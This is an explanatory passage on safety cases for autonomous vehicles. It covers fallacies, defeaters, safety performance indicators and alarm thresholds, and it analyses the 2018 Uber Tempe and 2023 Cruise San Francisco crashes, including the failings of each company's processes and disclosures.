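A failure may fall within the rate that the developer accepted. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) distinguishes events that the developer anticipated but expected to be rare from events that nobody anticipated. It concludes that an unanticipated event must mean a defect in the safety case, because the developer calculated the total risk from anticipated events alone. Such an event does show that the list of hazards was incomplete, but the top claim, that the car is safe enough, could still be true. For example, if a balloon wraps around the lidar once in a billion kilometres, the developer should add balloons to the list, but the overall risk will hardly change.

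The safety case may also make no claim about what happened. A safety case for a city taxi probably doesn't cover a car that rolls across the deck of a ferry. But developers must address foreseeable departures from the operational design domain in the safety case, so omitting one is a flaw.

In other cases, the car that failed differs from the one the safety case describes. If a garage mounted a camera two degrees too low, the detection claim may still hold for correctly calibrated cars. But the failure casts doubt on any claim that garages calibrate the cameras correctly, and if the safety case has no such claim, it needs one.

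A claim can also be false without the car doing anything wrong. If the camera misses a pedestrian it should have detected but the radar doesn't, the car yields and nobody complains, yet a claim about the camera may be false. Engineers can learn from these failures, which do the least harm.

### Working back through the argument

Greenwell, Strunk and Knight turn this reasoning into a procedure for investigators. It builds on Kelly and McDermid's *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, which describes how to trace the effect of a change through a safety argument. Tracing is necessary because the parts of a safety case depend heavily on one another. A seemingly minor change can therefore have a major impact, as Jaradat (2018) points out in *Contracts-based Maintenance of Safety Cases*.

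The investigators start with the safety case as it stood before the failure and finish with a corrected one:

1. They assume that the top claim was false and work down the tree to find the faulty evidence or assumption.
2. They look for everything else that relies on the same flaw, including the safety arguments for other systems.
3. They write lessons, each naming a part of the argument that nobody may use again as it stands.
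4. They write recommendations, each proposing a repaired piece of argument and any change to the system needed to make it true.

A lesson is a finding of fact, whereas a recommendation is only one way to respond to it. Accident reports usually put the call for change in the recommendations, so it may be lost when a developer rejects a recommendation as impractical. Under this procedure, a developer who rejects the recommendation must still repair the safety case's argument another way.

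The procedure needs a safety case that makes claims about the product itself. If it argues only that the developer followed an approved process, investigators may find no clear link between the failure and any step of that process.

The 2004 paper tries the idea on a warning system for air traffic controllers. The Minimum Safe Altitude Warning system compares each aircraft's altitude with a database of the terrain and alerts the controller if the aircraft is too low. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, introduced it in 1977 after a crash near Miami. Six more accidents followed in which it failed to help:

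| Accident | Problem with the warning | New lesson, according to the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Miami, 1972 | No automatic warning existed | Yes |
| Kansas City, 1989 | A configuration error excluded the area | Yes |
| Dulles, 1994 | Wrong configuration | No |
| Georgia, 1995 | Four warnings appeared on a screen that the controller wasn't watching | Yes |
| Maryland, 1996 | Someone had covered the alarm's speaker with paper and tape | No |
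| Guam, 1997 | The FAA had switched off warnings for almost the whole area | No |
| Houston, 1998 | Wrong configuration | No |

The FAA never wrote an explicit safety case for the system, so Greenwell and colleagues reconstructed one. After the Miami crash, its safety case would have included the premise that an automatic alert is enough to notify the controller. The Georgia crash showed that "alert" was too vague, because a light on an unwatched screen counted as one. The repaired premise requires an alert that controllers can see and hear. To rely on it, the FAA would have had to install speakers.

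Greenwell and colleagues suggest that at most three of the seven accidents would have happened if investigators had worked this way, but they say this is a hypothesis. Caution is warranted because they reconstructed the argument after reading the accident reports, which makes it easy to pick out the premises that later mattered. Someone writing the argument in 1977 might have written it differently, or thought the word "alert" was clear.

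The count of three new lessons also seems too low. The Maryland speaker showed that people will silence a system that gives too many false alarms, and the same thing had already happened on a larger scale at Guam. Greenwell and Knight's *What Should Aviation Safety Incidents Teach Us?* describes how the FAA stopped false alarms there by blocking all warnings within 54 nautical miles of the radar. The system covered a radius of 55 nautical miles, so the block left it monitoring less than 4 percent of its area. An inspector noted this in 1995 for information only and asked for no action. In August 1997 a Korean Air jet flew into a hill there, killing 228 people. In a simulation without the block, the system gave a warning 64 seconds before impact. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* lists the blocked warnings among the contributing causes.

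After Maryland, a search for every other claim that depended on staff leaving the warnings switched on might have found the problem at Guam. But such searches can also miss errors. The FAA completed a national review of the system's settings in 1996 because of the Dulles crash, and rechecked its installations after Guam. In 1998, investigators still found the same kind of error at Houston as at Dulles. The system was using a minimum altitude of 100 feet for the final approach when the correct figure was 402.

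### Fallacies in three safety cases

A developer does not have to wait for a failure to find bad reasoning. To see how common it is, two of the researchers behind the 2006 taxonomy independently read three published safety cases and marked every inference they thought faulty:

| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Agreed total, without duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe | 15 | 18 | 29 |
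| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Managing European airspace as a whole | 10 | 8 | 14 |

A typical fault in the first case was evidence that didn't bear on the claim. Four premises were offered for the claim that the design of the flight crews' training was valid, but three of them were only statements that someone had specified various parts of the training. In the airspace case, the argument went from the safety of each region to the safety of the whole but left out what happens when an aircraft passes between regions. The pedestrian-crossing tree similarly lacks a sub-claim about planning.

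Three safety cases are too few to show how common fallacies are in general. The researchers chose them from eight partly because people without specialist knowledge could follow them, and the two aviation cases were preliminary. A fallacy also does not mean that the system is dangerous, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

The disagreement between the reviewers may be more useful to anyone who runs safety reviews, because it suggests that a company relying on one reviewer will miss many flaws. The reviewers agreed on only four of the 29 fallacies in the first case. This was partly because reviewer A stopped marking an inference that kept recurring, but each reviewer also found two ambiguous passages, and none were the same.

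The resulting taxonomy has 33 fallacies in eight groups. One fallacy, arguing from ignorance, is especially tempting in a safety case. For example, developers might claim that they have identified every credible hazard because there is no evidence of any others. The claim would be reasonable if they had searched thoroughly for other hazards and found none.

### Defeaters

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence, or the reasoning that connects them. Bad reasoning is one kind of defeater. Engineers often write defeaters as "unless" clauses. For example, the claim "the drone's battery has enough charge to complete the flight" has the defeater "unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated".

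Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, collected defeaters from 10 papers containing six safety arguments, some of them their own, and sorted them into seven categories. Here they are with invented examples for the claim that a car yields to pedestrians at crossings:

| Category | The car yields, unless... |
|---|---|
| Logical fallacy | each part works alone but the parts interact badly |
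| Context | mud covers a camera |
| Evidence validity | the test recordings contain very few people pushing things |
| Requirements | the definition of "pedestrian" leaves out wheelchair users |
| Structure | the camera and radar share a power supply that fails |
| Adversary | someone shines a laser into the camera |
| Uncertainty | there is a hazard that nobody has thought of |

The paper covers learned components mainly under evidence validity. One example is a wind model whose training data left out the wind patterns around tall buildings. Another is drift, in which conditions change after the developer has collected the evidence.

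Gohar and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap and warn that a checklist can discourage people from thinking of new defeaters. They also judge one of their examples too harshly, classing "it has flown successfully in the last 100 flights" as a gambler's fallacy. It would be a fallacy to conclude from this that the drone is safe, but 100 independent flights without a failure do support a claim, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than about 3 percent of similar flights will fail.

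A defeater that nobody writes down is easily lost when staff leave. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record for defeaters, based on 16 criteria drawn from 46 papers. The record includes who raised the defeater, the event that revealed it, the system version, the conditions in which it applies, the developer's response, the remaining risk, and what should prompt another review. It also keeps arguments that the team rejected. The cards have been demonstrated on two examples but not yet tested with users. Even so, linking a defect record to a card would add missing information, because defect records typically name the affected claim without explaining why people had believed it.

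### Safety performance indicators

Defeaters identified by analysis alone are guesses about what might go wrong. To learn when something has gone wrong, a developer can attach a measurement to a claim in the safety case. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines a safety performance indicator as a measured metric with a threshold, where comparing the two counts for or against a claim in the safety case.

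If no safety claim depends on how smoothly a car corners, that metric measures only comfort and doesn't meet the definition. "Camera 1 misses 1 percent of pedestrians" doesn't meet it because it has no threshold, and nobody can set one without knowing what the other sensors catch. A failure rate calculated from a theoretical model doesn't qualify either, because nobody has measured it.

Koopman and Kane regard a claim as falsified if its metric is on the wrong side of the threshold. That is right for a claim such as "no car drives with an expired brake inspection". But a fleet can have a bad month by chance, so the threshold for a claim about a rate must allow for this before a violation can count against the claim. They accept this in a note, explaining that one incident in a single car need not invalidate a budget of one per 100 million kilometres. The company has to look at the whole fleet's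 history.

UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators, but the reasons for believing that they keep a safety case valid are often left unstated. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) makes those reasons explicit. For the indicators to work, the company must define enough of the right ones, collect and analyse violations promptly, and respond adequately. Responses range from updating the safety case, through lowering the cars' speed or closing off an area, to grounding the fleet.

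The paper then lists 11 challenges to its own argument. The most serious is that a claim can be false while its indicator looks fine. For example, a count of hard braking events won't reveal a car that never brakes. A large safety case also has too many claims for each to have an indicator.

Their remedy, which is sensible but untested, is another set of indicators that monitor the first set. If a collision occurs and no indicator lower in the tree had crossed its threshold, the company needs better indicators. The company should restrict the fleet immediately if new violations arrive before engineers have finished analysing the old ones, or if violations continue after a restriction that should have stopped them.

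### One event per 100 million kilometres

Koopman and Kane's budget makes a good example of how to set a threshold. Suppose that a safety case claims at most one failure of a certain kind per 100 million km, and that the true rate is exactly that. If the events are independent and the rate is constant, the number of events in 100 million km follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, so:

P(three or more) = 1 − *e*⁻¹(1 + 1 + 1/2) ≈ 8 percent

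P(four or more) = 1 − *e*⁻¹(1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6) ≈ 2 percent

One event is therefore no surprise at all, and even three could be bad luck. Four would be hard to explain if the claim were true. But a company that waits for four will often fail to notice that its cars are too dangerous:

| Alarm after | False alarm, if the true rate is 1 | Detection, if the true rate is 3 | Detection, if the true rate is 5 |
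|---|---|---|---|
| 1 event | 63% | 95% | 99% |
| 2 events | 26% | 80% | 96% |
| 3 events | 8% | 58% | 88% |
| 4 events | 2% | 35% | 73% |

If the alarm is set at four events, a fleet that fails three times as often as claimed has a 65 percent chance of driving 100 million km without triggering it. The right threshold depends on how much harm a missed problem or a false alarm would do. Two events are a sensible threshold when the event is a death and the response is a two-week review, but four may be better when the event is a scraped bumper and the response is to ground the fleet.

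A company can set more than one threshold. It could investigate every event, compare the causes after two, restrict the cars after three, and treat the claim as false after four unless it can show otherwise. Investigating every event avoids the mistake of using the budget as a reason not to investigate a death.

The chance that the claim is true also depends on how credible it was beforehand, so an 8 percent result does not mean that this chance is 8 percent. If engineers were initially 90 percent sure that the rate was 1 and thought that otherwise it was 5, three events should leave them about 80 percent sure that it is 1, and four events about 44 percent sure.

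The timing and causes of the events also matter. If the rate is 1 per 100 million km, the chance of any event in the first 5 million is only about 5 percent, so a single early failure can be a serious warning. Two events with the same cause are more alarming than two unrelated ones. If collisions with people pushing trolleys should account for a twentieth of that rate, the chance of two or more such collisions in 100 million km is about 1 in 800. These calculations are fair only if the company chose the distance and the category in advance, because almost any set of events looks remarkable if the category is chosen afterwards.

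A system with many indicators will produce some false alarms. If 200 claims each have an indicator with a 2 percent chance of a false alarm in each period, about four indicators will go off per period even if every claim is true. Staff who see too many false alarms may start to ignore them or switch them off, as they did at Guam.

Counting also takes a long time. A fleet that drives 50,000 km a day needs about five and a half years to cover 100 million km. If the developer restarts the count with every software release, the alarm may never go off. A better rule is to continue the count unless the developer can show that the new release removed the cause of the earlier events.

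All of this assumes that the company knows about every event. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) argues that the fidelity of operational evidence limits which reliability claims an assessor can justify. If recorders catch only half the events, a fleet with twice as many events as its budget allows will appear exactly on target.

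Some researchers would replace the alarm with a running level of confidence. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, divide opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. After *r* favourable observations and *s* unfavourable ones, belief is *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief is *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2), and the rest is uncertainty. In their example, a network that detects traffic cones in simulated roadworks found 2,334 cones in tests and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. Herd and colleagues then increase the uncertainty because the test data may be poor.

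In operation, belief in the claim rises gradually while the indicator stays within its threshold and drops immediately after a violation. The drop is deliberately larger than ordinary probability theory would justify, so the belief value is useful for prompting action but is a poor estimate of the probability that the claim is true. A company would still have to decide at what value to stop the cars.

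### The trolley case, claim by claim

Investigators who follow the 2004 procedure assume that the top claim of the pedestrian-crossing tree, that the car yields, was false when the car met the man with the trolley. They then examine the sub-claims about detection, prediction and stopping.

The main problem is detection, because the network located the man but misclassified him. Prediction is also in doubt, because the replays with perfect perception suggested a defect there. The incident provides no evidence about braking, because the software never commanded a stop.

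One miss wouldn't refute the detection claim if the developer had accepted a miss rate of 1 in 1,000. But the failure led investigators to look at people with trolleys, and in the retraining experiment the original network missed a fifth of them. The claim is therefore false for people with trolleys, although the overall miss rate could still be within the accepted limit if fewer than 1 pedestrian in 200 pushes one.

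As evidence, the developer used accurate detection results from recordings kept out of training, but wrongly assumed that these recordings represented the people the car would meet. The recordings came from the same collection as the training data, so they had the same gap. The 2006 taxonomy calls this an unrepresentative sample. The lesson could read: "It is not valid to assume that recordings from the training collection include every kind of pedestrian at crossings."

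The investigators then look for other claims that rest on the same assumption:

| Claim | How it depends on the assumption | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The car predicts whether pedestrians will cross | The team compared predicted paths with real paths in the same recordings | How many people in them push or pull something |
| The car detects cyclists | The test recordings came from the same collection | Cargo bikes and trailers |
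| A monitor notices unfamiliar scenes | Engineers tuned it on the same recordings | Whether it reacts to trolleys |
| A delivery van with the same network is safe | Its safety case cites the same test results | Whether the van's team knows about the incident |

The track tests did not use these recordings, but they had a similar gap if none of the dummies was pushing anything.

Retraining alone does not restore the claim, because the network retrained on trolleys still missed 6 percent of the people pushing them. The developer could narrow the claim to people who aren't pushing anything, but then the top claim would no longer follow, because people push trolleys over crossings.

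A better repair is to make the argument depend less on classification. The planning software could treat any object of roughly human size beside a crossing as someone who might step out. The detection sub-claim would then be that the car locates such objects early enough to stop, however it classifies them. Engineers could test this with trolleys, prams, wheelchairs and objects that aren't in the network's training data. The car would also slow down for more bins and signposts, so the claim that it doesn't cause rear-end collisions would need new evidence.

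The developer should also add an indicator to detect similar mistakes, such as the number of objects classified as stationary that then move onto a crossing, per 10,000 crossings.

### Confirmation bias

The people who maintain a safety case may not want to know when it is wrong, although everything so far assumes that they do. One reason is confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and favour evidence for what one already believes. Leveson has argued that engineers who must show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. Gohar and colleagues link several aviation incidents partly to flawed safety cases, and cite the review of the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. That review found that the people involved in the Nimrod's safety case widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for so long.

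Habli, Alexander and Hawkins work on safety cases themselves, but in *Safety Cases* they call this criticism credible. They reject some others, such as the complaint that developers always write the safety case at the end. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) calls for engineers to develop the argument alongside the system from the start, when they can still change the design in response to doubts.

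The usual remedy for the bias is to have someone argue the other side, through either a systematic search for defeaters or an outside review. Seven participants in *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) recommended using an outside reviewer. Neither method is guaranteed to work, and *LLMs as Judges* (2025) warns that safety cases of several hundred pages can lead reviewers to focus on presentation instead of the argument.

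Language models can also supply objections, without the career risk a human reviewer may face. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) examines 171 AI-generated objections, called defeaters, to two industrial safety cases, one for adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. One defeater is that nobody had analysed the internal workings of the cruise control's radar and machine-learning system. This objection is fair, but it applies to almost any learned component and gives an engineer little to act on.

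Failures in service are a better check, because the developer didn't select them. A biased developer can still explain them away as within budget, outside the operational design domain or the garage's fault. Each explanation is sometimes correct, so the developer should write down the budget, the domain's limits and the alarm thresholds before launch, and someone outside the project should decide whether an exception applies.

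### Whether safety cases work

Habli and colleagues find little evidence that safety cases make systems safer. They describe reports of successful large projects as little more than detailed anecdotes, and the main study they discuss relies on published literature and on interviews in which practitioners assessed their own methods. Ineffective safety cases would still do harm, because they use money that companies could spend on other safety work.

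They reply that weak evidence of benefit is not evidence that safety cases fail, and that most other safety methods also lack strong evidence because their effects are so hard to measure. Both points are true, but neither is a reason to spend money on safety cases. They more usefully suggest comparing safety cases with alternatives, such as detailed rules that tell developers what to do. Such rules may well be better for a conventional braking system, which engineers have understood for decades. They are a weaker alternative for a network that detects pedestrians, because nobody yet knows enough to write equally detailed rules for one. Habli and colleagues offer a similar but untested hypothesis for aircraft, that a more rigorous argument would help with self-taxiing software but make little difference to ordinary wheel brakes.

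A full comparison would be expensive because it would require developing the same aircraft twice, which no company will do. Studying whether failures ever lead companies to revise their safety cases would be much cheaper. If a company has investigated 200 failures and never revised a claim, either its original argument was extraordinarily good or nobody is using the safety case. A regulator could find out which by choosing ten of the failures and asking the company to name the claim that each one tested.

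## How investigations reveal weak processes and safety culture

A false claim in a safety case may come from one person's mistake, such as an engineer misreading a test result. The company can then correct the claim. But if its way of working makes such mistakes likely, many other claims are probably wrong too, and the company will discover them only as failures occur. Two crashes, of an Uber test car in 2018 and a Cruise taxi in 2023, left enough public evidence to try to tell which kind of problem each company had.

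### Signs of more than one person's mistake

Suppose an engineer changes a braking threshold without testing it, and a car then fails to brake. If a colleague reviewed the change, as the company requires, and overlooked the error, two people made mistakes. If the company doesn't require a review, its process is weak. If it requires one but teams skip it before every deadline, and managers know and say nothing, the problem is safety culture. Safety culture is the shared habits and priorities that shape how an organisation treats risk and bad news.

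A quick test is to ask whether another competent person in the same job would probably have done the same thing. Investigators can also look for the following signs, but they should rule out the more innocent explanations:

| Finding | Why it suggests a wider problem | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Several teams made the same mistake | Unrelated mistakes rarely coincide | The teams copied one faulty document |
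| Someone recorded a warning and nobody acted | The company had the information it needed | Hundreds of similar warnings had come to nothing |
| Witnesses knew long before managers did | Bad news moves slowly or gets filtered | The witnesses didn't realise that it mattered |
| People often broke a rule without consequences | Managers tolerated it | Nobody could do the job while following the rule |

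The same mistake in several teams can be very strong evidence of a company-wide problem. Suppose investigators find that three of a company's five teams skipped a required check. If the company is well run and each team independently skips the check 2 percent of the time, the chance of three or more skipping it is about 1 in 13,000. If pressure from management makes each team skip it half the time, the chance is 50 percent.

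Recorded warnings are weaker evidence, because hindsight makes them look clearer than they were at the time. Investigators should also count the warnings that the company acted on.

### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's self-driving unit killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 44 mph (71 km/h). An employee, the operator, sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the official accident report, sets out how the software interpreted what it detected:

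| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
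| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; collision imminent |

The car detected Herzberg when it was about 350 feet (107 metres) away, far enough to stop. But whenever the software changed her classification, it discarded its record of where she had been. Without that record, it could not detect that she was moving, so it treated her as stationary. When a classification lasted a little longer, the software predicted that she would travel along her lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not programmed it to consider that a pedestrian might intend to cross the road away from a crossing.

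Uber had also designed the software to delay emergency braking. Its engineers defined an emergency as a situation that required a deceleration above 7 metres per second squared, or one that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. For the first second of an emergency, the software neither braked nor alerted the operator. The delay was meant to let the software check that the hazard was real or let the operator take over. If the software could no longer avoid the collision within those limits after that second, it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, rather than braking hard to make the collision less severe.

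The engineers reasonably wanted to prevent false alarms from causing violent braking. Other vehicles had hit Uber's test cars from behind in 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents of the previous 18 months, although the NTSB does not say whether unnecessary braking caused any of these.

A rough calculation shows that the limit on how quickly the car's deceleration could build up mattered most, and that removing the one-second delay alone would have achieved little. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began, and it hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h). If it had begun braking immediately but kept to its limits, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph. With the build-up limit of 20 metres per second cubed that Uber adopted later, immediate braking would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph (37 km/h). These figures ignore any lag in the brakes themselves.

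An unmodified Volvo would probably have done better than Uber's test car. The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, but Uber switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake unit could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, and the standard car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an interest in the result, but the British organisation Thatcham Research also tested a standard car on a track. That car either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

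### A system that relied on one operator

In autumn 2017 Uber also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. The second person had logged events on a laptop, and a new tablet made logging easy enough for the operator to do alone. Other companies, such as Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019).

Uber had a separate reason for switching off the Volvo's braking, for limiting its own system's braking and for removing the second person. But each decision left the operator as the safeguard, and nobody had the job of considering all three together. The self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations covered the safety manager's duties but had no experience in safety management. This is good evidence of a weak process, because even a more careful engineer or operations manager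 could have had a sensible reason for any one of the three decisions and still missed their combined effect.

One part of Uber trained operators for a hazard that another part had left out of the software's design. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered pedestrians crossing the road away from crossings, and Uber used motorised dummies to train them for this. The software engineers may have known about the hazard and relied on the operators to handle it, but in that case somebody needed to check that the operators were watching.

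Uber had a camera pointing at the operator but rarely reviewed the recordings, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked those from her earlier shifts. On the night of the crash, she looked down towards where she had put her phone for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. If she behaved similarly on earlier shifts, a supervisor who checked ten random moments would have had about a 98 percent chance of seeing her look down at least once.

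She was not the only operator to break Uber's phone rule. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking it, and dismissed nine and retrained nine. This is the best evidence that the company had more than one careless employee. A violation rate would be stronger evidence, but Uber recorded only the checks that found a violation, so the 18 could have come from 20 checks or 2,000. Supervisors usually checked only after someone had reported a possible violation, which suggests that they missed others.

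### The dispute over blaming the operator

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the car because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It named three contributing factors at Uber: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency (the tendency to stop watching a machine that nearly always works). It called these "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture". The other contributing factors were that Herzberg, who was impaired by drugs, crossed outside a crosswalk, and that Arizona's transport department did too little to oversee testing.

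Arizona required no application from companies that tested with a person in the car. Federal oversight was also light. By late 2019, only 16 developers had sent NHTSA a voluntary safety self-assessment, while 62 had permits to test in California alone. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require the assessments and evaluate them.

The case against the operator is strong. She knew that Uber prohibited phone use, and her phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. Arizona prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber in 2019, and in 2020 they charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

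Critics of this outcome argue that Uber gave her a job that people are known to do badly. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they had little control over. The NTSB's findings partly support the critics' view, since the board described prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, wrote separately that the crash was predictable and avoidable. He accused Uber's managers of automation complacency too, because they had removed the second person when the tests were going well.

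Complacency does not fully excuse the operator, since streaming a show is more deliberate than letting attention drift. But whether she deserved punishment is a separate question from how to prevent the next crash. Uber employed 254 operators in Tempe, and punishing one of them did not make the work easier for the others. Under the but-for test, her inattention and the company's decisions were all causes. The NTSB's statement nevertheless puts her inattention in the main clause and lists the company's decisions as contributions, so a reader could easily conclude that the company's part was secondary.

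### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all road testing the day after the crash and resumed it nine months later, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Each car again had two people in it, and a new camera sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. The software now kept an object's history when its classification changed, allowed for pedestrians who cross anywhere, and braked hard even when braking could not prevent a collision. The Volvo's own braking now stayed on, because engineers had moved Uber's radars to another frequency and so solved the technical problem that had justified switching it off.

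In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian from 88 metres away and stopped the car in time. This is weak evidence that it would stop for other pedestrians, because the engineers knew which scene it had to handle.

Uber also created a separate safety department, let any employee request a halt to testing, and planned a full safety management system that would take four to five years to complete. The NTSB thought these organisational changes might bring the greatest long-term benefit. But Uber agreed to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora, another developer, in December 2020, so it is unknown whether the changes would have lasted.

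### San Francisco, 2023

By October 2023 Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was running driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October, one of them ran over a pedestrian and then dragged her along the road, injuring her severely.

Most of the public evidence comes from two investigations that Cruise commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what employees knew and what they told regulators, in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator. The engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the technical causes. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merged the two accounts into one timeline:

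| Seconds from impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian steps onto the crossing against the signal; the taxi is accelerating at 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the taxi's lane; the taxi has reached 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the next lane because oncoming traffic blocks her way |
| −2.9 | A Nissan with a human driver hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the taxi's lane, 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) ahead of it |
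| −0.25 | The taxi's software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph; its software diagnoses a side impact |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her at up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | It stops for good after about 20 feet (6 metres) |

The taxi dragged the pedestrian because its software misidentified the type of collision. The software classified collisions using what the taxi had been tracking just before impact. The taxi had tracked the pedestrian only intermittently since shortly after the Nissan hit her, and in the last moments its own body blocked most of the lidar's view of her. The software therefore classified the collision as a side impact. It was designed to clear the lane after a side impact, so the taxi started moving again a twentieth of a second after stopping.

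A camera on the taxi's left side showed her lower legs throughout, but the software did not classify or track them. The taxi stopped only because her body made a wheel slip, which the software treated as a fault in the vehicle's movement. Otherwise it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so the crash was a case of functional insufficiency. Exponent did find that a mapping error contributed to the decision to move, but, as Koopman notes, a car needs to cope with errors in its map.

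The Nissan's driver, who fled, had started the sequence, as Cruise emphasised, but the taxi could have responded better at several points. It had predicted paths for the pedestrian and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but its software did not account for that possibility. Exponent also found that the taxi would not have touched her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. Stopping from 18.4 mph within 21.5 feet takes a steady deceleration of about 5.2 metres per second squared, which most cars can manage on a dry road. Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

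### Safety claims that the crash refuted

Cruise's safety case is not public. The claims below are reconstructions of what it probably contained in some form:

| Reconstructed claim | What the crash showed |
|---|---|
| The taxi brakes promptly for a person who enters its lane | It took about half a second to command braking |
| After a collision, the software knows what the taxi hit and where | It diagnosed a side impact while running over a pedestrian |
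| Pulling over after a minor collision reduces risk | Pulling over made her injuries much worse |
| Remote staff can stop a dangerous manoeuvre after a collision | The taxi moved before anyone could assess the scene |
| The company learns of serious harm quickly and reports it fully | Both failed |

One crash does not disprove the claims about braking and diagnosis if Cruise stated them as rates. But the claim about remote staff would have been false after every collision in which the software made the taxi pull over, because the taxi was not designed to wait for the staff.

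Koopman argues that after a collision, a car should locate every vulnerable road user nearby, including anyone who may be underneath it, before it moves. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to install software that it said would have kept the taxi stationary.

### How the news travelled at Cruise

Remote-assistance contractors in Arizona connected to the taxi within five seconds, while it was still dragging the pedestrian. One later said you could see and hear the bumps. In San Francisco, a contractor at the scene found blood and skin two to three car lengths from where the taxi had stopped, and photographed the trail. Yet the first company-wide message about the dragging came at 3:45 the next morning, more than six hours after the crash. The engineer who wrote it had inferred the dragging from data held by the remote-assistance centre. Koopman notes that there is no sign that Cruise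 spoke to the remote-assistance contractors until more than a week later.

Twenty minutes after the crash, Cruise's incident team rated it "Sev-1", a minor collision, apparently because the remote-assistance centre had described it that way. Cruise paged up to 200 more employees only after the team raised the rating to "Sev-0", a major collision, at 11:31 pm. Cruise had a written playbook for Sev-0 events, but at least one employee said that staff abandoned it as "too manually intensive". Quinn Emanuel found other facts that supported this account.

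Cruise's senior staff spent much of the night trying to correct news stories that blamed the taxi and left out the Nissan. After they learned that the taxi had dragged the pedestrian, they chose not to update what they had told the press. For hours, Cruise's communications staff kept telling reporters that the taxi had stopped immediately after hitting the pedestrian.

Regulators also got an incomplete account. On the morning of 3 October, staff preparing to brief NHTSA identified the dragging as the "biggest issue". They planned to play a full video and answer questions about it, but the internet connection failed repeatedly, nobody asked about the dragging, and nobody at Cruise mentioned it. Much the same happened with California's vehicle regulator, the DMV, which maintains that it never saw the part of the video showing the dragging.

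NHTSA received the full video that afternoon, but Cruise's first written report left out the dragging, even though the form asks what happened after a crash. A paralegal drafted the report, and the deputy general counsel and the communications director had to approve it. The paralegal then filed the ten-day report without a second review and stated that there were no updates. The 30-day report was the first to mention that the taxi had pulled the pedestrian forward, which General Motors had urged Cruise to include.

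The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, 11 employees involved in briefing regulators left, and Cruise cut its workforce by 24 percent.

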